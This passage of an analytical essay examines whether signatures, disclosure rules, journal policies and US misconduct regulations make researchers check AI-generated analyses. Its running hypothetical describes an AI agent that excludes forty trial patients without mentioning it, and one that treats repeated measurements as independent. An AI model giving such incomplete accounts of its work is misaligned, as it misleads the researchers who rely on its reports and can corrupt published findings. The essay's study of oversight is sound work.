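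*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of seven randomised trials in which reviewers learned that authors, other reviewers or the public would know their names. This improved review quality by 0.14 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.24), or about a tenth of a point on the *BMJ*'s scale. The effect is probably real, but it is only a quarter of the improvement the editors had considered worthwhile. The estimate excludes Godlee's trial, the only one of the seven with planted errors, because Bruce and colleagues used that trial only for its rejection rates.

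A more recent review, *The academic impact of Open Science*, describes the effects on quality as neutral to positive. Some of its positive evidence comes from journals where reviewers choose whether to sign. At one such publisher, signed reviews were 15 percent longer than unsigned ones. But reviewers who have written a thorough review may be more willing to sign it, just as pilots who had checked their instruments may have been more willing to call themselves accountable.

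### Refusals and kinder verdicts

Asking reviewers to sign also made them harder to recruit. In the 1999 trial, 35 percent of those asked to sign declined to review the paper, compared with 23 percent of those promised anonymity. The difference only just reached significance (p = 0.0499). Of the 44 who declined to sign, nine gave opposition to open review as their main reason.

In the 2010 trial, 55 percent of the 1,039 people invited declined, but they did so before learning which group they would be in, and most were busy or did not reply. Nobody withdrew after learning that their review might go online. Van Rooyen and colleagues could not tell how many would have refused an ordinary request. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied 18,525 reviews at five journals and found that publishing the reports did not significantly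 reduce people's willingness to review. But *The present and future of peer review* points out that publishing a report and revealing who wrote it are separate decisions. A reviewer might agree to have a report published but refuse to be named.

The average review may even improve if reviewers who refuse to sign drop out. At the psychiatry journal, 34 reviewers refused to take part in the trial but went on reviewing anonymously. Their reviews scored 2.78, compared with 3.14 for unsigned reviews by people who had been willing to sign. If signing became compulsory, the journal would lose some of its weaker reviewers, but the rest would have more papers to read.

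Reviewers who sign their reviews also recommend rejection less often. At the psychiatry journal, they recommended rejecting 18 percent of papers, compared with 33 percent for reviewers who did not sign. Bruce and colleagues put the combined odds ratio for recommending rejection at 0.56, so if anonymous reviewers would recommend rejecting 40 of 100 papers, reviewers who sign would recommend rejecting about 27.

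None of these trials established which papers deserved to be rejected, so the anonymous reviewers may have been too harsh. But fear of giving offence is a likely explanation for the signed reviewers' greater leniency. Lerner and Tetlock expected accountability to help when people do not know their audience's views, but a reviewer who signs knows what the author wants to hear. The author may also sit on the panel that decides the reviewer's next grant. A junior researcher who has to sign therefore has reason to read more carefully, but also to keep quiet about the problems she finds.

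Supporters of signed reviews have come to rely less on the argument that signing improves quality. In a later article, Godlee argued that signing does not seem to make reviews less useful, but acknowledged that it appears to increase refusals to review and favourable recommendations. Van Rooyen and colleagues considered it unjust for anonymous reviewers to judge named authors. That may be reason enough to make reviewers sign, whether or not they find more errors when they do.

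### Auditors who sign in their own names

An auditor's position is closer to the biologist's in that the person who takes responsibility has to decide how far to trust other people's work. A senior member of the accounting firm, called the engagement partner, leads each audit and takes responsibility for it, but a team does much of the work.

In Britain, the Companies Act has required the partner leading an audit to sign the report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. The American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, proposed a similar rule in 2009 and argued that "the act of signing itself" would make partners feel more accountable. Accounting firms objected that partners already had reputations to protect and that signing would expose them to lawsuits. After six years of argument, the regulator adopted a weaker rule. Since 31 January 2017, American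 firms have had to name the partner on a separate form, while the audit report still carries only the firm's name. The form appears on the regulator's website up to 35 days after the company files the report.

Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the company's accounts, most commonly abnormal accruals. Accruals are amounts that a company counts towards its profit before or after the cash changes hands, such as an unpaid invoice. Managers have to estimate some of them and can use these estimates to make profits look better. Researchers calculate a company's normal accruals and treat a large departure from them as a sign that the managers adjusted the figures and the auditor let them.

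Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British audits before and after the signature requirement took effect. In the first year, abnormal accruals fell significantly and companies were less likely to meet an earnings threshold, a common target for managers who adjust profits. Auditors expressed reservations about the accounts more often, and audit fees rose. Comparing British companies with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe gave broadly similar results.

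Chan Li later examined the American rule with three other colleagues in *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) and reached a different conclusion. They first compared the same companies one year before and one year after the change. Abnormal accruals and the estimated risk of misstated accounts both fell, although auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls appeared to get worse. They then tested whether these changes were larger than those at three groups of companies that the rule should not have affected: companies that already named their audit partners at shareholder meetings, companies that had received their audit reports shortly before the rule took effect, and British companies.

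After this correction, companies reported bad news in their earnings sooner, but the other eight measures of quality showed no significant effect. Fees rose by about 4 percent relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the other two groups. In some further tests, accruals also fell among companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, where a partner has more to fear from a mistake.

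Researchers probably disagree about the American rule because some comparisons lacked a control group. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported a significant improvement in audit quality in the rule's first year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an earlier version of that study compared companies only with their own previous years. Cunningham and colleagues also found improvements with this method, but most disappeared when they added a control group.

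### Why the British and American results differ

Three explanations seem plausible. British partners sign the report, while American partners are named on a form that few people read. American partners already faced lawsuits and inspections, so naming them may have added little. Britain went through other changes at the same time, including further parts of the Companies Act and the 2008 financial crisis.

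Dutch audit partners also have to sign, so the Netherlands offers a test of the first explanation. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, compared Dutch audits under the signature rule with earlier Dutch audits and with British audits from before Britain had its own rule. They found no substantial change in quality, and their calculations suggest they would have detected an economically significant one.

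Canada provides a test of all three, because its rules on identifying the audit partner took effect at different times for different companies. Auditors in Quebec had to put the partner's permit number in their reports from late 2008. Canadian companies also listed in the United States later came under the American rule, and the remaining companies eventually had to have the partner's name in the report itself. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* (Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois, 2024) uses these differences to compare companies in the same country under the same economic conditions. It measures audit quality in eight ways, including whether a company later had to correct its accounts, and follows the Quebec rule over a longer period.

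Only three of the study's 32 main results showed a significant improvement. If naming had no effect, 32 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce one or two significant results on average. Putting the name in the report did not bring a widespread improvement either, so the American form can't be the only reason for the lack of one. Canadian auditors also work under less strict regulation than American ones, which should have left more room for improvement.

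That makes the third explanation the most likely. *The facade of accountability* (2025) casts further doubt on the British result. It compares British companies with companies in four European markets that had introduced signatures earlier, and reports that abnormal accruals rose in Britain after the change. It attributes the rise to companies using the signature as a symbol of good auditing while they continued to manipulate their profits. We can't determine the companies' motives from the data, but if a different comparison group can reverse the result, neither study is a reliable basis for claims about signatures.

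The evidence in favour of signing is stronger in the laboratory. Blay, Gooden and colleagues, in *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality*, had participants act as auditors in an experimental market. Disclosing their identities reduced misreporting, and requiring a signature as well reduced it further. The effect came from participants who were more sensitive to social norms. But misreporting is usually a matter of honesty, unlike automation bias. A biologist who doesn't know that forty patients are missing isn't being dishonest. Signing might usefully stop her from hiding the problem, but only after she has looked for it and found it.

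### Signing for work that a machine did

None of these studies involved an automated aid. Reviewers expect to find faults in papers, and in these trials they recommended rejecting many of them. The biologist, who has just seen twenty sound analyses, has much less reason to expect a fault in the next. If signing did little to help reviewers who were already looking for faults, it seems unlikely to help the biologist much.

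The reviewers, however, usually had only the manuscript, so even one who badly wanted to avoid embarrassment could not have compared the raw and cleaned data. The biologist can compare them in seconds. Being named might therefore have more effect on her than on a reviewer, provided it made her want to check.

Another difficulty is that everyone in these studies was already accountable to someone. Editors know who their anonymous reviewers are and can decide whether to ask them again. American audit partners answered to their firms and their regulator before the public could look up their names. The studies measured the effect of revealing these people's identities to others, so they don't show how carefully people would work if nobody knew who they were. Taking scientists' names off their papers might still do a great deal of harm.

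Most new rules about AI don't change whose name is public, though. The biologist's name was always going to be on the paper. A journal that reminds her she is responsible for her agent's work, or asks her to declare that she used an agent, adds even less visibility than the *BMJ* did when it told reviewers that their signed reports might go online. Those reviewers had a much larger audience to consider, but they spent only 25 more minutes on their reviews, far less than the two days the biologist would need for a full check, and the reviews were no better.

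Signatures may help most when someone refuses to sign. If the statistician on a biologist's paper won't sign an analysis he hasn't seen, the biologist learns that nobody has checked it. This works only if he can refuse without losing something he needs, such as credit for the rest of his work on the trial.

Adding a person with a specific job may also help more than publicising the name of someone who already has a general one. Bruce and colleagues found two trials in which a journal added a statistical reviewer, and the final papers improved by 0.58 standard deviations. This can't be compared directly with the 0.14 for naming reviewers, which measured the quality of reviews. The scale for the final papers rated how clearly and completely authors had described their research, not whether it was right. But a complete description has to include how many patients were in the raw data and in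 the analysis, and reporting both numbers would lead the biologist to the missing forty patients.

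## The medical journal editors' rules on AI-assisted work

If the biologist sends her drug trial to a medical journal, the journal's rules on authorship will probably come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The committee is a small group of editors, but many journals outside it follow its Recommendations. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who has done all four of the following:

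- contributed substantially to the design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data
- drafted the paper or reviewed it critically
- approved the final version
- agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The last criterion is mainly a promise about what happens after somebody asks a question, although it sounds like the accountability that helped students in the flight simulator. The biologist could make that promise without opening the raw data. If a reader noticed a year later that forty patients were missing, the biologist would keep her promise by investigating.

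The editors also expect an author to be able to identify which co-authors are responsible for which other parts of the work, and to have confidence in the integrity of their contributions. Having to name the person responsible for the regression could help, because the authors might discover that nobody had looked at it. Confidence in colleagues is less useful. In the chemical-plant experiments, people checked less when they could see that a very reliable partner had already approved the product.

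### Contributors and guarantors

*Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?* traces the authorship criteria partly to "gift" authorship, the practice of adding colleagues who had done little or none of the research. Gift authors helped John Darsee and later Robert Slutsky to publish many fraudulent papers. Some of these colleagues happily took credit for the papers, then disowned them when people raised questions.

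In 1997, Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed replacing authors with contributors. Each paper would list what each person had done, and each person would answer for that part. One or more contributors would also serve as guarantors, making an extra effort to ensure the integrity of the whole project and answering for all of it. The ICMJE considered replacing author lists with contributor lists but kept authors. It now strongly encourages journals to publish each person's contributions, and its section on authorship does not mention guarantors. The corresponding author takes primary responsibility only for communicating with the journal.

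The list of tasks in the 1997 proposal makes each person's work visible, much like the individual feedback that stopped people loafing when they shared the monitoring of a simulated plant. The proposal also calls for a guarantor, who is meant to catch problems that no one's listed task covers. But the guarantor of a large paper has to rely on a team, as an audit partner does, and publicly naming audit partners did little to improve the quality of audits.

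AI agents make contributor lists harder to interpret. Crediting someone with the statistical analysis used to mean that they chose the model and wrote the code, but now it may mean that they typed a paragraph of instructions and read the result. The lists would be more informative if they included checks as separate tasks.

### What changed in January 2026

In January, the ICMJE (2026) added sections on AI (Section V) and authors' access to data (Section III.L.2) to its Recommendations. Much of Section V repeats guidance found elsewhere in the document.

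ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says researchers should not list a chatbot or other AI tool as an author, because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Authors should disclose their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. Humans are responsible for everything they submit, so authors should carefully review and edit AI output. If authors hide their use of AI, editors may require a correction and in some circumstances may treat the concealment as misconduct. Funders define misconduct in their own ways, and the preprint server arXiv separately penalizes unchecked AI output.

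Where authors should disclose AI use depends on what the AI did. They should mention writing help in the acknowledgments and describe any use for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. ICMJE's *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* tells authors to give enough detail for others to replicate the approach, including the tool, its version and, where applicable, the prompts. Whether or not they used AI, authors should also describe their statistical methods well enough for a knowledgeable reader with the original data to verify the results.

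That older rule about statistics may do more to expose errors than the new one about prompts. An agent given the same prompt twice may clean the data in two different ways, so a reader can tell what happened to the forty patients from the code and the data, but not from the prompt alone.

The editors clearly had something like automation bias in mind. They warn in ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* that AI output can sound authoritative while being incorrect, incomplete or biased, and conclude that humans are "ultimately responsible" for reviewing it, but don't specify which humans. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* adds that authors should check the accuracy of their content before submission, and that editors should ask authors whether and how they used AI, though it warns that some authors will not admit it.

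The new section on data access comes closer to making individuals responsible. It appears in ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, but its wording is not limited to trials. All authors should be able to review the data behind the results. When academics work with non-academics, such as drug company staff, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Editors may ask which authors had access and took part.

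Co-authors can have access to data without reviewing it. If the biologist puts the raw table in a folder shared with all her co-authors, they all have access, even if none of them opens it.

### COPE, Elsevier and the JAMA Network

Other organisations have similar rules. In a February 2023 position statement, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises editors and publishers, says AI tools cannot be authors, tells authors to disclose AI data analysis in the methods section, and holds them fully responsible for the parts an AI tool produced. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found 97 journals with guidelines on AI. All of them barred AI authors, and 96 required disclosure.

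Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* gives authors a template declaration, in which they fill in the name of the tool and their reason for using it. The rest is standard text stating that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed" and take full responsibility for the published article. Elsevier also tells authors to document the extent of their oversight, but the template has no space for this, so the statement about review would be the same whether an author spent two days checking or ten minutes.

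This declaration covers only the preparation of the manuscript. Elsevier wants authors who used AI to write or edit research code to describe this in detail in the methods section, and it applies the same standards of validity and reproducibility whether a person or an AI wrote the code. For manuscripts, it also recommends that authors keep logs, prompts, outputs and evidence of their review, such as tracked changes. Editors may ask to see these records. The same advice would be more valuable for data analysis, where readers are less likely to notice a mistake.

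The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, tightened its rules in August 2026. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), authors may no longer use AI to generate references or to draft opinion articles. They may use AI in their research methods if they fully describe how. When they have to disclose AI use in the acknowledgments, they must give the software, version, manufacturer and dates, explain what the AI did, and confirm that they take full responsibility for the accuracy of its output. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the network calling authors' responsibility for accuracy a "foundational tenet".

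Some rules require more detail about AI-run analyses. PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of a Philippine journal of head and neck surgery, requires authors to describe such analyses in both the abstract and the methods section, and to provide the full prompt with the date and time. Journal Metrics describes GAMER, a nine-item checklist that 51 experts from 26 countries developed for reporting the use of generative AI in medical research itself. These details help readers repeat what the AI did, but readers can't tell from them whether an author checked the result.

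### Five authors and a regression

Suppose a biologist, a statistician, two doctors and a trial manager write a paper on whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Nurses measured the blood pressure of each of 200 patients three times. An AI agent wrote and ran the regression code, and reported that the drug lowered blood pressure by 4 points with a standard error of 1.6. The effect is 2.5 times its standard error, so it is statistically significant (p is about 0.01).

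The agent treated the 600 measurements as independent. If two measurements of the same patient have a correlation of 0.8, the true variance of the estimate is larger by a factor of

1 + (3 − 1) × 0.8 = 2.6.

The standard error should therefore be about 1.6 times as large, or 2.6 points. The effect is then only 1.55 times its standard error, and p rises to about 0.12. The estimate of 4 points is unchanged, but the paper no longer has good evidence that the drug works.

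Under the ICMJE's rules, authors should carefully review AI output and check its accuracy, so the authors collectively should have caught this. No rule assigns the job to the statistician or anyone else. If one of the doctors works for the drug's manufacturer, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data, but that author only has to be *able* to take part in the analysis.

The five authors could follow every rule that requires a written record without noticing the error. They would name the agent, its version and the prompts in the methods section, mention the agent in the cover letter, and all approve the final version. These disclosures would describe the agent in detail but include very little about the authors.

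| Possible error | What the journal would probably receive | What would show that someone had checked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent dropped patients | The number of patients analysed | Patient counts from the raw and cleaned tables, with the name of the person who compared them |
| The model ignores repeated measurements | A description of the regression | A note from the statistician comparing the model with the trial protocol |
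| The code doesn't match the description | The agent's name, version and prompts | The code, and the results of a separate run by a named author |
| A cited paper doesn't support the claim | A list of references | The relevant passage from each paper, with the name of the person who found it |

The ICMJE's rules already allow a contributor list to include much of the last column. For example, the list could state that the trial manager compared the patient counts and that the statistician wrote his own version of the regression before seeing the agent's. The statistician would hesitate to sign the second statement if it were false, because it is so specific. But he could sign a general statement that the authors had reviewed the output even if he had only read the page of results.

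Two published acknowledgments show the difference between collective and individual responsibility. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, used an AI model to help write their analysis code. They state that "human expert review" validated the model's output and that "the authors" take responsibility for its accuracy. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, used a model to sort authors' declarations into categories. They state that Roy Perlis takes responsibility for the integrity of the model's output, so an editor with a question about the categories would know whom to ask. But neither statement describes what anyone checked, such as how many of the model's categories a person compared with the original declarations.

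### How the rules compare with the experiments

In the Berlin experiments, people checked less when only their team's performance counted. Making all five authors accountable for everything may therefore lead to less checking than giving each of them one part, even though it sounds stricter. The ICMJE's fourth criterion applies to every author in the same way, so a journal cannot easily tell who neglected the regression. Contributor lists and the question about data access are the main exceptions.

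The timing is also only partly right. Authors can read the rules before they begin, and the ICMJE ideally wants them to decide who will be an author when they plan the work. But they receive the journal's specific questions at submission, when the agent's result is already in the abstract and all five have approved it. They are then more likely to defend their position than to reconsider it, like the people in the experiment on political opinions who had already taken a side. A journal could publish its exact questions in advance, but that would help only authors who already knew where they would submit.

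Responsibility for a paper's accuracy is a form of outcome accountability, which an author may never have to face. The methods section describes the agent's process rather than the authors', so authors could meet the ICMJE's disclosure rules without explaining how they decided that the agent was right.

What editors ask also matters. Authors can give the answer an editor wants to "Did you carefully review the output?" without opening a file, but they have to look at the data to answer "How many patients does the raw table contain?" The ICMJE's question about access falls between these two. It asks for names, and a truthful answer might reveal that only the person who wrote the prompt took part in the analysis. But editors don't have to ask it, and an author who opened the data for a minute could honestly say she had access.

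### How often authors disclose their use of AI

Nobody has yet tested whether these rules make authors check more carefully. The available studies measure whether authors disclose their use of AI, which is much easier to count.

The BMJ Group has required authors to answer a question about AI since April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, found that few of them reported using it. MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) describes a similar result at the JAMA Network, which has required disclosure since August 2023. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* counted disclosures in published articles. He and Bu (2025) did the same across many fields in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*.

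| Papers | Number examined | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, April to November 2024 | 25,114 | 5.7% |
| Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals, August 2023 to October 2025 | more than 105,000 | 3.3% |
| Empirical articles in medical education journals | 2,046 | 2.5% |
| Papers in many fields, published since 2023 | 75,172 | 0.1% |

The last figure counts only help with writing that authors reported in the methods section or acknowledgments, so it probably misses some disclosures.

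In surveys that AlFayyad and colleagues cite, between 28 and 76 percent of researchers said they had used AI in their research. Comparing these figures with disclosure rates exaggerates the gap, since a researcher who has used AI once may have written several papers without it, and many journals don't want authors to report simple grammar checks. Studies that use software to detect AI-written text are a fairer test. Wolfrath and colleagues ran a detector on 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*. It flagged 195 as containing AI-written text, and only six of those disclosed using AI for writing. But the detector had flagged up to 2.2 percent of articles a month even before ChatGPT was popular. At that rate, false alarms would account for about 160 of the 195, so many of the flagged articles without a disclosure may not have contained AI-written text. The most recent articles are better evidence,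 because by March 2025 the detector was flagging 11 percent, far more than its earlier rate of false alarms would explain.

The American Association for Cancer Research found something similar in its ten journals. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, report that a detector flagged 23 percent of the abstracts submitted in 2024. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a report in *Nature* that fewer than 25 percent of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required disclosure. That figure presumably covers only authors whose papers the detector had flagged, since a quarter of all authors would be about as many as the detector found.

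Disclosures of data analysis are rarer still. A preprint of the BMJ study, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, covers 25,114 manuscripts and lists 31 whose authors reported using AI to analyse data and 15 whose authors reported using it to write code. At the JAMA Network, statistical modelling and other data analysis made up 13.6 percent of disclosed uses, or about 0.45 percent of all submissions. Most of these manuscripts date from before agents could carry out a whole analysis, so the true rate of use may also have been low. But if disclosure habits stay similar, editors will seldom know that an agent ran a regression they could ask about.

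The BMJ study also found that each additional author reduced the odds of disclosure by about 1 percent. This is consistent with coauthors leaving it to each other to mention the AI, but the effect is tiny. A ten-author paper would have odds only about 9 percent lower than a single-author paper, and large teams may differ from small ones in many other ways.

### Whether journal policies changed behaviour

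A study by He and Bu compared journals with and without AI policies, covering 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70 percent of the journals had a policy, which nearly always required disclosure. The share of AI-written text grew at a similar rate in both groups.

He and Bu conclude that the policies have largely failed to restrain the use of AI or to make it transparent. Judging the policies by how much AI is used is slightly unfair, because most of them permitted AI and only asked authors to report it, so even perfect compliance might not reduce its use. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some of the papers may have been published before their journal had one.

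A better test is whether authors disclose more in journals that tell them to. Of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use, two thirds were in journals with disclosure policies, and about the same share of journals had such policies. This suggests the policies made little difference, but the number of papers is small, and a proper comparison would need the total number of papers each group of journals published.

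The cancer journals' ban on peer reviewers using AI also had only a brief effect. Detected uses fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter after the ban, then began rising again. That is a drop of 26 percent, although Evanko and Di Natale describe it as more than 50 percent. Reviewers are easier to supervise than authors because the journal chooses them and can decide not to invite them again.

Disclosure of AI use at the JAMA Network rose from 1.7 percent of submissions to 6.0 percent over about two years. AI use was also rising, so authors didn't necessarily become more forthcoming.

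### A formality, and why editors keep it

Matsubara (2026), a critic of the present rules, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that journals don't explain how they will judge a disclosure. Authors may fear that an editor will mark down a polished manuscript because they used AI, or will wonder why they didn't use it if the English is poor. Matsubara also argues that it is unclear what needs disclosing. His argument concerns only writing, but a biologist could have the same worry about disclosing that an AI agent did her statistics.

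There is some evidence that AI-assisted papers do worse. Papers that the detector flagged at the cancer journals were more likely to be rejected before peer review. The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) interprets this as bias against disclosed AI use, but the detector flagged papers based on their text, and authors usually had not disclosed any AI use. The flagged papers may have been weaker. At the JAMA Network, manuscripts that editors rejected or authors withdrew before review were also more likely to disclose AI use than those that editors accepted or sent back for revision, and weaker papers could explain this too. Authors who hear of these figures may still decide that disclosing AI use is risky.

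Critics can also argue that if a sentence anyone can copy earns an editor's approval, authors have little reason to write a more informative one. In the interviews for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, most editors of health professions education journals expected authors to name the tool, describe the task and attest that they were responsible for the material. One praised a disclosure that the author had "reviewed and adapted" all the AI's content. Another could not remember ever seeing a disclosure in the methods section, where the ICMJE wants authors to report AI data analysis.

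AlFayyad and colleagues concluded that compulsory questions about AI may have only limited value. Perlis, who edits the JAMA Network's AI channel and led its study, thinks AI use is "absolutely underreported" but still considers the questions valuable. He told MedPage Today that authors who disclose AI use "at least momentarily consider" that they remain wholly responsible for the article. He added that journals have to trust authors about AI use, as they do about other parts of a submission.

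A momentary reminder could prompt a quick check, such as comparing the patient counts. The experiment with recruiters gives little reason to expect more, because people who read that they were responsible didn't check the dashboard measurably more than the others. The reminder also reaches only authors who are already willing to disclose.

Editors also have reasons for the rules that don't depend on better checking. An author who has accepted full responsibility can't later blame the agent, as Darsee's co-authors blamed him. A disclosure in the methods section shows a reviewer where to look for an AI's mistakes, and it may become more useful if journals make it easier to find. JMIR (2023), a publisher of digital health journals, changed its policy in October 2026 so that authors answer a dedicated question about generative AI when they submit a paper and when they resubmit it, and it publishes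 the disclosure.

Journals could also ask a random sample of authors for evidence of checking. Suppose the JAMA Network announced that it would ask a named author of one submission in twenty for the patient counts and the results of a second run of the code. At its recent rate of about 4,000 submissions a month, it would make about 200 requests a month, or about 15 for each of its 13 journals, and far fewer if editors asked only about papers they intended to accept. On the earlier assumptions, the biologist had a one in 250 chance of being blamed for an agent's error. Under this policy, an author like her would have a one in twenty chance of having to show what she had checked, and she would know this before she opened the agent's results.

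## Research funders' rules and the US definition of misconduct

If the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for the biologist's drug trial, she answers to NIH and her university as well as to a journal. NIH can withdraw her funding, and her university must look into any credible allegation that she falsified data. But NIH's most specific rules on AI cover how researchers write grant applications, which they usually do long before they have any results to check.

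### Applications written with AI

NIH (2025) limited each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications a year after AI tools had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 in a single round. Starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline, it also stopped considering applications if the whole or any section is "substantially developed by AI", because it does not regard these as the applicant's original ideas. Applicants may still use AI for limited parts of the work, but NIH did not define "substantially".

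If NIH detects the AI use after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research. Meanwhile, NIH can disallow costs, withhold future awards, and suspend or end the grant.

Both the university and the principal investigator vouch for a grant application. Under NIH's Grants Policy Statement, an authorised official signs for the university, which must also obtain the investigator's written assurance that the application is true, complete and accurate to the best of her knowledge, and that she accepts responsibility for the project's scientific conduct. They make these promises before the project starts, so neither has a particular analysis in mind, and the official will probably never see the raw data.

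In May 2026, NIH (2026) and ORI published reminders that repeated the limits on applications and also covered the research itself. The agencies advised researchers to describe how they used AI in data analysis, including methods for reproducing the work, and to confirm that information is accurate. They warned that generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way could be fabrication or falsification. They did not specify who should confirm the accuracy, and they did not ask for a record of the confirmation.

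### Fabrication, falsification and honest error

Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), universities had to apply a revised misconduct regulation from January 2026. It covers research supported by the Public Health Service, which includes NIH. Fordham University's *Public Health Service Regulation* gives the three acts that count as misconduct:

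- Fabrication is making up data or results and recording or reporting them.
- Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the research record misrepresents the research.
- Plagiarism is using someone else's ideas, processes, results or words without giving appropriate credit.

Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct. According to the regulation's text in the eCFR, the online federal code, a university must also prove that the act departed significantly from the field's accepted practices and that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly before it can make a finding of misconduct. The university needs to show only that its case is more likely true than not.

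The previous regulation, from 2005, did not define those three states of mind. The new definitions appear in the Office of Research Integrity (ORI)'s *State of Mind* (2026), a non-binding guide for universities. People act intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, and knowingly if they are aware of it. They act recklessly if they show "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. ORI had also proposed to define honest error as "a mistake made in good faith", but dropped the definition after public comments, according to Mondaq's *ORI Issues Final Rule with Modernized and Streamlined Regulations*.

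Universities also had to adopt procedures that comply with the revised regulation and submit them by 30 April 2026, according to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI)'s *Implementing the Final Rule* (2025). In each university's annual report to ORI, an official certifies that the university has procedures for handling allegations and follows them, but nobody certifies that a scientist has checked an AI agent's work.

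### Forty missing patients

Suppose the biologist's trial had 240 patients, half on the drug and half on a placebo. Under the protocol, anyone who stops treatment counts as not having improved. Thirty patients stopped taking the drug and ten stopped taking the placebo, which left their records incomplete. The AI agent excluded all forty from the analysis without mentioning it.

| Patients in the analysis | Improved on the drug | Improved on the placebo | Difference | p |
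|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 | 54 of 120 (45%) | 48 of 120 (40%) | 5 points | 0.43 |
| The 200 the agent kept | 54 of 90 (60%) | 48 of 110 (44%) | 16 points | 0.02 |

The biologist published the second result without comparing the patient counts. That result misrepresents the trial by omitting data, so it fits the description of falsification. Whether she committed misconduct depends largely on what she knew.

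Her lawyer would argue that this was an honest error. She did not know about the missing patients, and the agent's last twenty analyses were sound. ORI's guide also supports her, because although she was careless, the regulation doesn't punish carelessness. A university would have to show that she knew there was a risk "under the particular circumstances", not just that she departed from accepted practices or should have taken more care.

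The university could reply that every scientist now knows AI makes mistakes. NIH warned in its 2025 notice that using AI may result in fabricated citations and other kinds of misconduct, and her journal told her to review AI output carefully. Someone who knows this and won't take a few seconds to compare two numbers in a drug trial looks indifferent to the risk. The university could also cite *ORI v. Kreipke*, a 2018 case that a law firm describes in *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*. The case supports the view that an author responsible for a paper can be liable for recklessly permitting false material in it, but it came before the regulation defined recklessness.

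The biologist has the better argument on these facts. If a general awareness that AI makes mistakes were enough, almost any scientist who missed an AI's error would be reckless, and ORI would have had no reason to mention particular circumstances. Small changes to the facts could alter the answer:

| What the biologist knew | Case for recklessness |
|---|---|
| The agent had always been right, and its report didn't mention exclusions | Weak |
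| The agent's log listed forty exclusions, but she never opened it | Uncertain, because she had the information without knowing it |
| The same agent had dropped patients from an earlier trial | Strong |
| She noticed that the counts differed and published without asking why | Strong, and if she understood the reason, she acted knowingly |

The university's case might be a little stronger if the agent had invented data, because AI is better known for making things up than for leaving things out. But statisticians often fill gaps in data with estimates, which is acceptable if they use a sound method and report it. If an agent did this and the biologist described the estimates as measurements, she would be publishing made-up data, even though the same numbers would have been legitimate if labeled accurately.

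### What ORI has advised about AI

ORI released guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. According to the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, the guidance applies existing definitions and creates no new rules. Using AI to process data without disclosing that use may be evidence of falsification. Disclosure can help a researcher's defence, but does not protect her if her use of AI departed from accepted practices. If an AI tool alters research data, the researcher has to prove that the alteration was an honest error.

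The university still has to prove that the biologist was reckless, even though that last point sounds as though she is guilty until she proves otherwise. If nobody can establish what she knew, both sides may fail to prove their case, and the university then can't make a finding of misconduct.

*The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, by the consultancy Ankura, reports that under the guidance, AI detectors should not be the only basis for a finding of misconduct. Invented references may count as fabricated data where the references are the data, as in a literature review, but otherwise may fall outside the definition. NIH and ORI did not draw this distinction in May, when they warned that presenting invented references as real could be fabrication. Neither Ankura nor the University of Arizona mentions any case in which ORI has ruled on an unchecked AI analysis.

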